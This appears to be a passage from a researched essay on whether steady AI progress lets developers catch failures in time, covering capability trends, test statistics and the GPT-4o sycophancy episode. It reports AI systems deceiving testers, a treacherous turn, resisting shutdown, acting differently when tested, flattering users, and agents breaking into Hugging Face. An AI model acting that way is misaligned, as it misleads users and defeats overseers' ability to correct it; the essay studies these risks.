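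The same curve gives a score of about 14% for Claude Opus 5, which is at 161.6 points, but ARC Prize measured 30% in July. General capability may therefore explain much of the leap, but not all of it. The curve was also known only in hindsight, so a developer who saw a score of 0.5% in March could not have told how close the steep part was.

Researchers had argued over a version of this problem since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the suddenness came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and earns a mark only if every digit is right. A model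 that gets each digit right 70% of the time will score about 3%, since 0.7 to the tenth power is about 0.028. At 90% per digit it will score 35%, and at 99% it will score 90%. Partial marks for each correct digit would have shown a steady improvement.

That settled part of the dispute, but Zhengxiao Du and colleagues later found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models did no better than chance until they had become good enough at predicting text, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters for safety. If a cyberattack does harm only after ten successful steps in a row, a model can become dangerous quite suddenly while its skill at each step improves gradually.

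OpenAI's cyber ratings rose quickly. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated that model as High in February 2026 as a precaution. It designated Astra Critical just under seven months later. The two models are about 10 points apart on the ECI, which is less than a year's progress. A rating changes when a model crosses a threshold that OpenAI set, so the move from High to Critical does not prove a jump in ability. But under the Preparedness Framework, the move meant that OpenAI needed adequate safeguards during development instead of by deployment, and it had seven months to prepare for that.

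### What drove the line

The ECI's straight line also does not show a change in how OpenAI improved its models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published its internal measurements of perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Perplexity reflects pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, but not the reinforcement learning that follows.

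Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI record rose by nearly 30 points. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and he calls the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap.

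Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI trends, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens after GPT-4, and the figures may not correct for that. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the shape.

If the graph is roughly right, what OpenAI learned about models trained heavily by reward may not apply to models that improved through better pretraining, even though both lie on the same line. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the related point that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level on the perplexity graph.

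### How fast lessons go out of date

A smooth trend can still be too fast to learn from. Epoch AI's change from 6 to 14 points a year means that a given amount of progress takes less than half as long. Epoch used a method that looks for a break in the trend, and dated an acceleration of about 90% in its index to April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

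METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

Suppose a developer takes nine months to find a fault, understand it and build a fix into a new system. OpenAI took about that long to release GPT-2. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 times in that period, which multiplies it by 2^2.25, or about 4.8. The fix would then be used in systems that can handle tasks almost five times as long as the system with the original fault could.

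The result is sensitive to both numbers. The 89-day doubling time in the table below comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which covers models since 2024. The seven-month doubling time is METR's older estimate for 2019 to 2025.

| Time to apply a lesson | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
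| 9 months | 8.4 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 18 months | 71 times | 23 times | 5.9 times |

Lessons about scammers may survive such growth, but a method that relies on a person reading through everything the model did will suffer.

It is also unclear how long the trend has lasted. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by spring 2026 its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", so nobody can tell from these tests whether improvement in the best models has since sped up or slowed down. A correction in March 2026 cut some recent values by up to 20%, which is only about six weeks of progress at the four-month rate.

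Benchmark tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons expected from models' ECI scores with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the expected horizon was 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend predicts.

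Naam's point about level is stronger than his point about speed. If real work improved at the same rate as the benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would put it about 20 months behind them, and the ratio of 4.8 would still hold. OpenAI's figures suggest that something like this may be happening at lower success rates. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

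In both months, doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points. A rise of 22 or 23 points therefore corresponds to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, close to the rate of one doubling every four months. This is a crude estimate from four numbers, and OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, it suggests that the trend is not limited to benchmarks.

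### Whether AI is accelerating AI research

OpenAI has long expected AI to speed up its own development, which would leave less time to learn from each system.

Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement speeds up research by a larger factor than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose a gain of ten points takes a year and makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next ten points need 1.5 times as much work, they also take a year and the pace stays constant. If they need only 1.2 times as much, they take 0.8 years, the following ten take 0.64, and the intervals keep shrinking. In this simple model, an unlimited number of gains would fit into five years, but in reality limits on chips or energy, or experiments that take a fixed time, would prevent this.

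AI already does a good deal of OpenAI's research work. In September 2026 the company wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, but that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

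The November figures support that caution. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents' daily work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days, an 11-fold increase. By OpenAI's version of the ECI, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 for the whole field since late 2024. The two rates cover different models and periods, and recent research may not yet have reached a finished model, but the gain is much smaller than the growth in agents' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* likewise notes that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress.

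Staff value the agents more than this comparison might suggest. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. Someone willing to lose 40% of a team presumably thinks the agents make the remaining 60% at least as productive as the whole team would be without them, a gain of about two-thirds. Yet the specialists OpenAI asked about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra credited most of the main ideas to people. One pretraining researcher thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure how long that would last.

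The strongest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic's models. METR published a graph of them, including unreleased ones, on a variant of the ECI. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reads the recent trend as 29 points a year. dprkay suspects that a one-off jump came with the larger Mythos models, and that using them internally then accelerated progress moderately. A slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well, dprkay finds. METR rejected the idea that there had been only a jump.

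Another writer on the same forum, nostalgebraist, doubts that AI's help with research is the cause. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when agents were too weak to have contributed much, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, rather than the whole field doubling twice to four times its old pace. This is what one would expect if each company had begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at a different time.

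This explanation accounts for both changes with one cause. A self-sustaining process should produce further acceleration, which the public ECI data do not show. The data cannot rule out such a process, though, because Anthropic's faster period is short, and help from AI might begin to matter just as the gains from reasoning run out, which would keep the trend line straight for a while.

Pachocki thought the situation was urgent enough to publish the perplexity figures even though they would show competitors where OpenAI stood. He wants developers to use the measure in shared safety standards and in any future effort to control the pace of progress. Mowshowitz takes the figures as further evidence that progress is accelerating. OpenAI says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue.

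The perplexity graph also includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. If the interval between generations shrinks inside a company, its staff may see continuous progress through many small improvements, while the public sees jumps because it gets only every third or fourth model.

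## What must be true for failures to show in time

Steady progress helps iterative deployment only if people can learn something about the next system from the failures of the current one. Seven things have to go right for that to happen. A coding agent that sometimes reports that its tests passed when they failed can serve as an example.

1. A milder form of the failure comes first. The agent misreports a test on a hobbyist's website before a successor does the same with a hospital's software.
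2. Someone notices it. The hobbyist runs the tests again and sees them fail.
3. Someone recognises the cause. The developer finds that training rewarded reports of success, and does not put the case down to a passing glitch.
4. The lesson carries over to the next system. The next agent learns in a similar way, so correcting the reward makes its reports accurate too.
5. There is time to apply the lesson. The developer finishes the correction before hospitals adopt the next agent.
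6. People can undo the harm done so far. The hobbyist restores yesterday's version of the website.
7. The developer acts despite the cost. It postpones a launch to retrain the agent, although a rival is about to release one.

If each condition held independently 90% of the time, all seven would hold only about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). For a 90% chance overall, each would have to hold about 98.5% of the time. The odds improve if a fault gives several warnings. With three independent warnings, each with a 48% chance of leading to a fix, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time. But repeated warnings often fail for the same reason. If nobody reruns the agent's tests, the second and third false reports will go unnoticed like the first.

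### Where continuity helps

Continuity helps with three of these conditions at most. Small steps between systems make it more likely that a weak form of a fault appears before a strong one, and that the next system shares the faults of the last. If the steps also come slowly, developers have time to apply what they learn. But continuity does not ensure that anyone will rerun the tests, find the cause or restore lost data, or that a company will agree to postpone a launch.

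Even the help with those three is limited, because many small steps can lead far from where they began. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a safety researcher in the 1970s, who would have learned nothing useful about today's AI from industrial robot arms.

Even continuous progress can be too fast for developers to fix faults in time. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height but which nobody would want to ski down. Tom Davidson, whose forecast Alexander is discussing, expects AI to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. If a developer needs nine months to fix a fault, it gets four rounds of learning in those three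 years.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) partly accepts a more hopeful view, that safety will "take care of itself" because people who use AI for critical work will pay to make it safe. But the essay cautions that markets and other institutions need time to adapt, and technical safety work also takes time, while AI may advance too fast for either.

### How much a clean record proves

If a developer runs n independent test sessions, each with a probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. When no failures are seen, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

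After 100,000 clean sessions, the failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 3 in 100,000. A popular service may handle a billion sessions, and at the upper limit 30,000 of them would fail. To lower that limit to one expected failure in a billion sessions, the developer would need about three billion clean ones.

This arithmetic also supports OpenAI's case for learning from real use. A test of 100,000 sessions has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 100 million sessions. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by December 2025. If each had one session a week, the failure would occur about eight times in the first week. But if users noticed and reported only one failure in a hundred, the developer would wait about three months, on average, for the first report.

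The bound is also looser when observers miss some failures. If they notice a fraction d of failures, n sessions with no observed failures limit the failure rate to about 3/(n × d). If they notice 20%, 100,000 such sessions are still consistent with up to about 150,000 failures per billion sessions.

Repeating prompts can also weaken a test. Suppose the 100,000 sessions consist of 1,000 prompts run 100 times each, and the model handles each prompt the same way every time. The developer then has only 1,000 independent results, which are consistent with up to three million failures in a billion.

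The bound also applies only to the mix of uses in the test. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions were long, unsupervised tasks. The failure rate for those tasks could be as high as 3 in 1,000. If customers later use the model this way in 500 million of a billion sessions, the clean record is consistent with as many as 1.5 million failures among them. If the test had included no such tasks, it would set no limit on their failure rate.

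The bound stops holding in the same way when a failure happens only under conditions that the tests never include. If a cashier steals only when the security camera is off, footage of a million sales will show no theft, and recording another million won't reveal any.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, discusses the Volkswagen emissions scandal in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught this by testing cars on the road and by working out how the software produced the misleading readings. Both would be harder with a dangerous AI, because a developer can't safely give it a real chance to overpower people to see what it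 does, and researchers still understand little of how such models work inside.

### When seeing no misuse means little

The same reasoning applies when a developer searches for misuse and finds none. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that people are misusing a model, and that its search would detect such misuse only 20% of the time. Suppose also that the search never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule, which shows how far evidence should change a belief, then gives:

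chance of misuse after finding none = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%

The search has lowered the developer's estimate by only six percentage points. To bring it down to 5%, the developer would need a search that detects misuse about 95% of the time. Ten independent searches that each detect misuse 20% of the time would lower it to about 10%. But if every search covers the same public forums and the abusers never post there, searching ten times is no better than searching once. OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2 had this weakness.

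### Failures that wait for an opportunity

Failures that appear only when an AI gets the opportunity are central to the case that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made in *Superintelligence* (2014). In a passage reprinted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years of gradual progress with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck that crashes or a military drone that fires on civilians. Investigators blame poor judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is". Researchers then test a general AI in a sandbox, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows, but it turns against them once they let it out.

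While a system is weak, cooperating is the best way to get what it is after. Once it is strong enough, it can pursue its aims directly. Bostrom calls this change a treacherous turn. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, distinguishes the point at which a system can take what it wants by force from the point at which it can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals. A system that reaches the first point could stop cooperating without having deceived anyone earlier, just as two parties may trade honestly while neither can rob the other and stop trading when one of them can.

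In Bostrom's story, progress is gradual until the turn, so smooth progress would not prevent the disaster. The story gives reason to doubt two conditions: that a milder failure comes first, since the system behaves well until it can win, and that someone notices, since the system may hide its plans.

Bostrom adds that a system might malfunction in a reassuring way, so that engineers who look for the cause wrongly think they have learned something and trust its successor more. In another variant, lessons from a system's early behavior later stop applying. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money, until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

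In terms of the misuse example, a perfect deceiver has a 0% chance of detection, so years of good behaviour would leave a 50% suspicion at 50%. This makes the argument hard to answer but also hard to test. Taken to its limit, it would apply to any well-behaved system, including one with no hidden aims.

But a deceptive system is unlikely to be perfect at deception from the start. If that skill grows gradually, some systems should attempt deception before they are good at it, or misjudge their opportunity, and people will catch them. Suppose five generations of systems were all deceptive and developers had a 30% chance of catching each one. All five would escape detection only about 17% of the time. If developers had caught none, someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the systems were all deceptive should lower that estimate to about 14%.

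Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes a related point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of arguments. He argues that training weeds out systems that hold back their abilities, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things. People will therefore see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can build molecular machines.

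This is a good answer to hidden abilities but a weaker one to hidden aims. Training wouldn't penalize a system that does every task as well as it can but cooperates only while it has to. Christiano largely accepts this, writing that at some level of ability, a very wide range of motives would lead a system to perform well in training, because doing so helps it keep its influence.

Nobody has tested the most important premises here. Bostrom's argument depends on systems becoming skilled at concealment before a clumsy attempt exposes them, while the reply depends on clumsy attempts being common and developers responding to them well. If developers only punish each deception they catch, later systems may become harder to catch, and the 30% in the example would fall with each generation.

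### Problems that training hides

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this kind of hiding can happen without the AI scheming. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on his dashboard. Some fix faults, but over time they also write software that fails without an error message. Customers have as many problems as before, but the executive sees fewer of them.

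Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind ChatGPT, has the same effect. People reward answers that look good to them, so training favours mistakes that people overlook. In one case, a neural network learned to hold its hand in front of a ball so that its human judges thought it had grasped it. If Wentworth is right, developers are less likely to notice failures. They may also fail to recognise the causes of the failures they do notice, because a developer that trains away the visible symptom may think it has fixed the fault.

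Suppose researchers change how they train a deceptive system and then catch it deceiving them less often. The system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught. Karnofsky calls this uncertainty the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while he hid his doping. Karnofsky thinks the third outcome could still be useful if developers audited the system often enough in real use, but good behaviour under audit would not show what the system would do once it could overpower people.

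A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that he treats iteration as either working or failing. The same training may fix some problems and hide others. Suppose a model has 100 faults and people can see 80 of them. If training removes 75 of the visible faults, the model is much better, with 25 left. But people can now see 5 of those 25, so the visible share has fallen from 80% to 20%. If training had hidden 10 of the 75 instead of removing them, the model would have 30 hidden faults, up from 20.

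Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad the hidden faults are. The commenter preferred to think of iteration as working to varying degrees, with a threshold above which humanity survives. Feedback from people might then raise a developer above that threshold, or early failures might help researchers find something better.

Wentworth replied that companies already fix the faults their customers notice, without help from safety researchers. He argued that extra research on such faults would matter only if existing efforts fell just short of what was needed, which he thinks unlikely. He put the chance that iteration fails for AGI close to 1. His examples show ways it could fail, but they don't justify a number that high. His premise that few cases fall just short is also untested.

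### Problems people do not know to look for

Sometimes a failure is hidden only because nobody asks the right question. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works, and he shares it online. He never asked whether someone could turn it into a bomb, so the model's answer left out how easy that would be. Tests of the generator would have shown only that it produced power. The example challenges the assumption that people will notice a failure, and also the assumption that they can undo the harm, since nobody can recall a design once it is public.

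Having another AI suggest what to ask may not help someone who can't judge its advice. Wentworth illustrates this with a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that it gives visions of distant places. He lacks the background to judge which is right, and testing the claim himself would mean mixing explosives on the advice of a machine he may have no reason to trust. Acting on bad advice once could end any chance of learning.

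Christiano disagrees about how hard it is to check advice. He writes that in almost every area of research, checking a solution is much easier than finding it. A mathematician may need years to find a proof that others can check in days. He also expects AI to help with alignment research well before it is catastrophically dangerous, by generating ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes. This reply assumes that checking stays easy when the system that proposes a solution knows far more than the people who check it. Experience with human research can't settle whether it does, because the expert who checks a proof usually knows nearly as much mathematics as the one who wrote it.

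A harm may also appear too slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people took decades to become clear. Wentworth argues that laboratory tests could not have shown this harm, because they would have had to run for decades on a large scale, which is what happened when everyone used the fuel. Countries eventually banned leaded petrol for cars, so people did learn from the failure, but too late for those already harmed. A slow harm from AI could violate the condition that there is time to apply the lesson, even if AI itself advanced slowly.

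Trial and error also works badly when nobody can measure the goal. Wentworth takes this argument from Christiano, who gives the example of a campaigner trying to get Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can test many approaches and keep whatever works. But the same method can't help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. A company that measures only user satisfaction might gradually make a model worse for its users while its satisfaction scores rise. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Christiano considers this effect far less decisive than Wentworth does.

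### The first critical try

Yudkowsky mainly disputes the condition that people can undo the harm. He accepts that people can learn from their mistakes with weak systems, because they survive those mistakes. But he expects that at some level of ability, an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Alignment therefore has to work the first time anyone runs a system at that level, which he calls the first critical try.

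He also doubts that lessons from weak systems will carry over. As AI becomes more intelligent, it gains new options, and new problems may appear or problems that were fixed early may return. One such problem is a system that tries to look more aligned than it is. If this arises about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, roughly half of them will appear only after systems have begun to mislead their testers.

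Karnofsky makes a similar argument more cautiously. When he wrote, researchers had few AI systems that seemed to deceive their supervisors, so studying deception was like studying human medicine with only lab mice. That is a reason to doubt the condition that a milder failure comes first. He considered the problem temporary and wanted researchers to deliberately train weak systems to deceive while this was fairly safe. Researchers now have more to study, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

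Karnofsky compares preparing for AI far beyond human ability to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. Such systems might coordinate so well that nobody could use one to supervise another, or they might reason with concepts people could never learn. Methods that had worked on earlier systems could then fail without anyone noticing. He is not confident either way about whether this will happen.

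Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he thinks people can learn from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses having only one critical try with being unable to learn beforehand. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures, and they can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Christiano thinks the problems that deception hides add little to the overall danger, because unsolved deception will be fatal by itself, and solving it will let researchers study the problems it was hiding.

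He also sees no reason to expect a drastic leap from weak to strong systems, because developers will keep training AI as it gradually improves. Christiano (2018) made the general argument in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that system will already transform the world. Developers and governments would then have some experience with a similar system before they face AGI itself.

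Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, meaning that the economy will double over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. Doubling in four years still requires growth of about 19% a year. By 2022 he was also warning that, once AI had a large impact, the world would more likely take years than decades to become unrecognisable, and could take months.

A comment on Wentworth's essay frames this dispute as a question of how many attempts people get before the one that counts. In a sudden takeoff they get none, while in a gradual one they get a limited number, and the problem keeps changing between attempts. Davidson's three years allow four rounds. If each had an independent 30% chance of solving alignment, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one succeeded, compared with 30% for a single attempt. That would still leave a 24% chance of reaching the critical attempt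 without a solution.

Christiano's argument depends on weak systems having faults similar enough to those of strong ones. Yudkowsky's depends on important faults appearing only once systems are dangerous, or on too many appearing at once to fix. Researchers can test parts of both claims on weaker models, but they can't test them fully without building a system as capable as the ones in dispute.

### Whether theory has predicted well

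OpenAI prefers experience to theory partly because, as it wrote in 2023, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Christiano criticises Yudkowsky on similar grounds. He writes that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have lost many of them to people with views like Christiano's. As examples, Christiano says that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, and that he expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

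This is fair criticism of Yudkowsky's confidence but thin evidence about how AI will fail. An opponent chose both examples, and one of them has nothing to do with AI. Christiano also says he states most of his disagreements without arguing for them. Even if one theorist has predicted poorly, experience with weak systems may still be a poor guide to how strong ones behave.

Theorists' failure to solve a problem is also weak evidence that nobody can. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people correct it or shut it down. Christiano thinks we can infer little from this about whether such an agent is possible, because society has put very little effort into alignment and MIRI could not have solved most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

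In Bostrom's story, alarmists have predicted disaster many times by the time researchers release the AI, and they have always been wrong. People would see the same failed predictions whether the danger were imaginary or began only at a level of ability that no system had reached, so the record does little to distinguish the two possibilities. A theory of hidden failure is easier to judge when it predicts something researchers can check now, such as models behaving differently when they recognise a test.

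### Whether a warning leads to action

Christiano is optimistic about research but not about what people will do with it. He writes that in most fields, failures force people to fix a problem before they can go further. With AI, developers can probably sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes alignment a vastly harder institutional problem but not a much harder scientific one. If he is right, iterative deployment depends most on its last condition, that the developer acts despite the cost.

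He also expects that people won't agree AI is catastrophically risky until it already poses a serious threat each year, and that they may not respond usefully even then. In 2019 he thought humanity was about as likely as not to respond well to a new problem with very high stakes. The response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

Early failures can also teach people to ignore warnings. Alexander recalls that Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to blackmail users in 2023, and that everyone laughed it off because nobody had come to harm. People noticed this mild failure, but those who saw it mainly as a joke had little reason to look for the cause.

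A developer may have a financial reason to go ahead with a release even when it understands the warning. Suppose the release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and a delay that would prevent the damage costs the developer $1 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $500 million, so releasing the model is cheaper. Competition raises the cost of delay further, because customers may leave and not return.

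Legal liability, regulation or the developer's own principles can change that calculation. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and its own warning about Astra's cyber capabilities. This shows that a developer can accept at least a short delay while its rivals continue.

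## What public use has revealed

Over the first two years of the GPT-3 API, OpenAI could compare how people misused the model with how it had expected them to misuse it.

### Misuse of GPT-3

OpenAI designed its first usage rules and detection system mainly around two dangers, influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and malicious software written with Codex. By March 2022, it had caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

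Early on, OpenAI limited how much text customers could generate at a time, because propagandists had previously written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried longer outputs with a small group of customers, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts, which can make a misleading story look popular, might be the greater risk. OpenAI could have reached that conclusion without deployment, since Eric Zelikman's greatest fear about GPT-2 in 2019 was floods of short comments.

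OpenAI discovered the misuse by monitoring its own service. It did not report how long each kind took to find, but it admitted that it had responded more slowly where it had no clear policy. It then improved its policies and extended its detection to the misuse it had found. It also learned that academic tests were a poor guide to these problems. Some measured only one narrow bias, and others used multiple-choice questions, although customers used GPT-3 to write freely. OpenAI could close a spammer's account, but it could not recall spam already sent or help anyone who had already taken the medicine.

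OpenAI's surprise does not prove that influence operations were rare, because skilled abusers are the hardest to observe, as they had been with GPT-2. If OpenAI caught 80% of spammers and 10% of propagandists, it would catch eight spammers for every propagandist even if there were equal numbers of each. Abuse by state-backed groups did turn up later, and OpenAI (2024) mentioned in a safety update that May that it and Microsoft had jointly disclosed it.

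### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's best-documented surprise was a case of misalignment in which the model agreed with ordinary users too readily. More than 70 outside experts had helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, but the problem came with an update almost a year later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

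OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

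A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user feedback for 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

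OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before release on prepared sets of prompts, generally gave good results. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also checked the model's answers on suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made this work part of its launch process. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new model with the old one, and the small number of users who were given the new model seemed to like it.

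The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings. The update had partly trained the model to earn those ratings, and the flattery that earned them would also let it pass the test. OpenAI was in much the same position as the software executive in John Wentworth's essay, whose dashboard showed fewer errors because his programmers had learned to hide them.

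OpenAI's expert testers talked to each new model in what staff called "vibe checks", and some said that this one "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not explicitly on their list of things to check, even though the company had discussed the risk for a while, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched the update, which it later said was the wrong call.

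OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for giving too much weight to short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it could not take back the advice people had already received, and it did not estimate how many had acted on it.

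OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) as reasons to stop a launch, even when the A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is a tester's judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, considered an extra trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations.

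The feedback loop worked quickly here. But a few testers had rightly suspected a problem before launch, so mass use mainly gave OpenAI the certainty to act. The rollback only restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and families later alleged in court that GPT-4o had been dangerously sycophantic from the start.

### Estimates of users in distress

One lesson OpenAI took from the episode was that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated what share of users showed signs of serious distress. TechBriefly (2025) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, which can be used to convert those shares into numbers of people.

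| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The number of different people could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to nearly 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

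OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of these conversations, asked outside clinicians to review them, and then searched ChatGPT's traffic for matches. When such conversations are this rare, false alarms can outnumber correct finds, as with the detectors for GPT-2's text. If 700 of every million users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, a search that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would add 999 false cases. OpenAI did not publish its error rates, but it acknowledged that it had to tolerate some false positives and that small differences in method could change the figures significantly.

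The figures describe signs in conversations, not diagnoses. People suffered from psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before ChatGPT, and the estimates do not show whether talking to it made anyone better or worse. They also cover only a typical week. Different people are in crisis in different weeks, so the number affected over a year is probably much higher.

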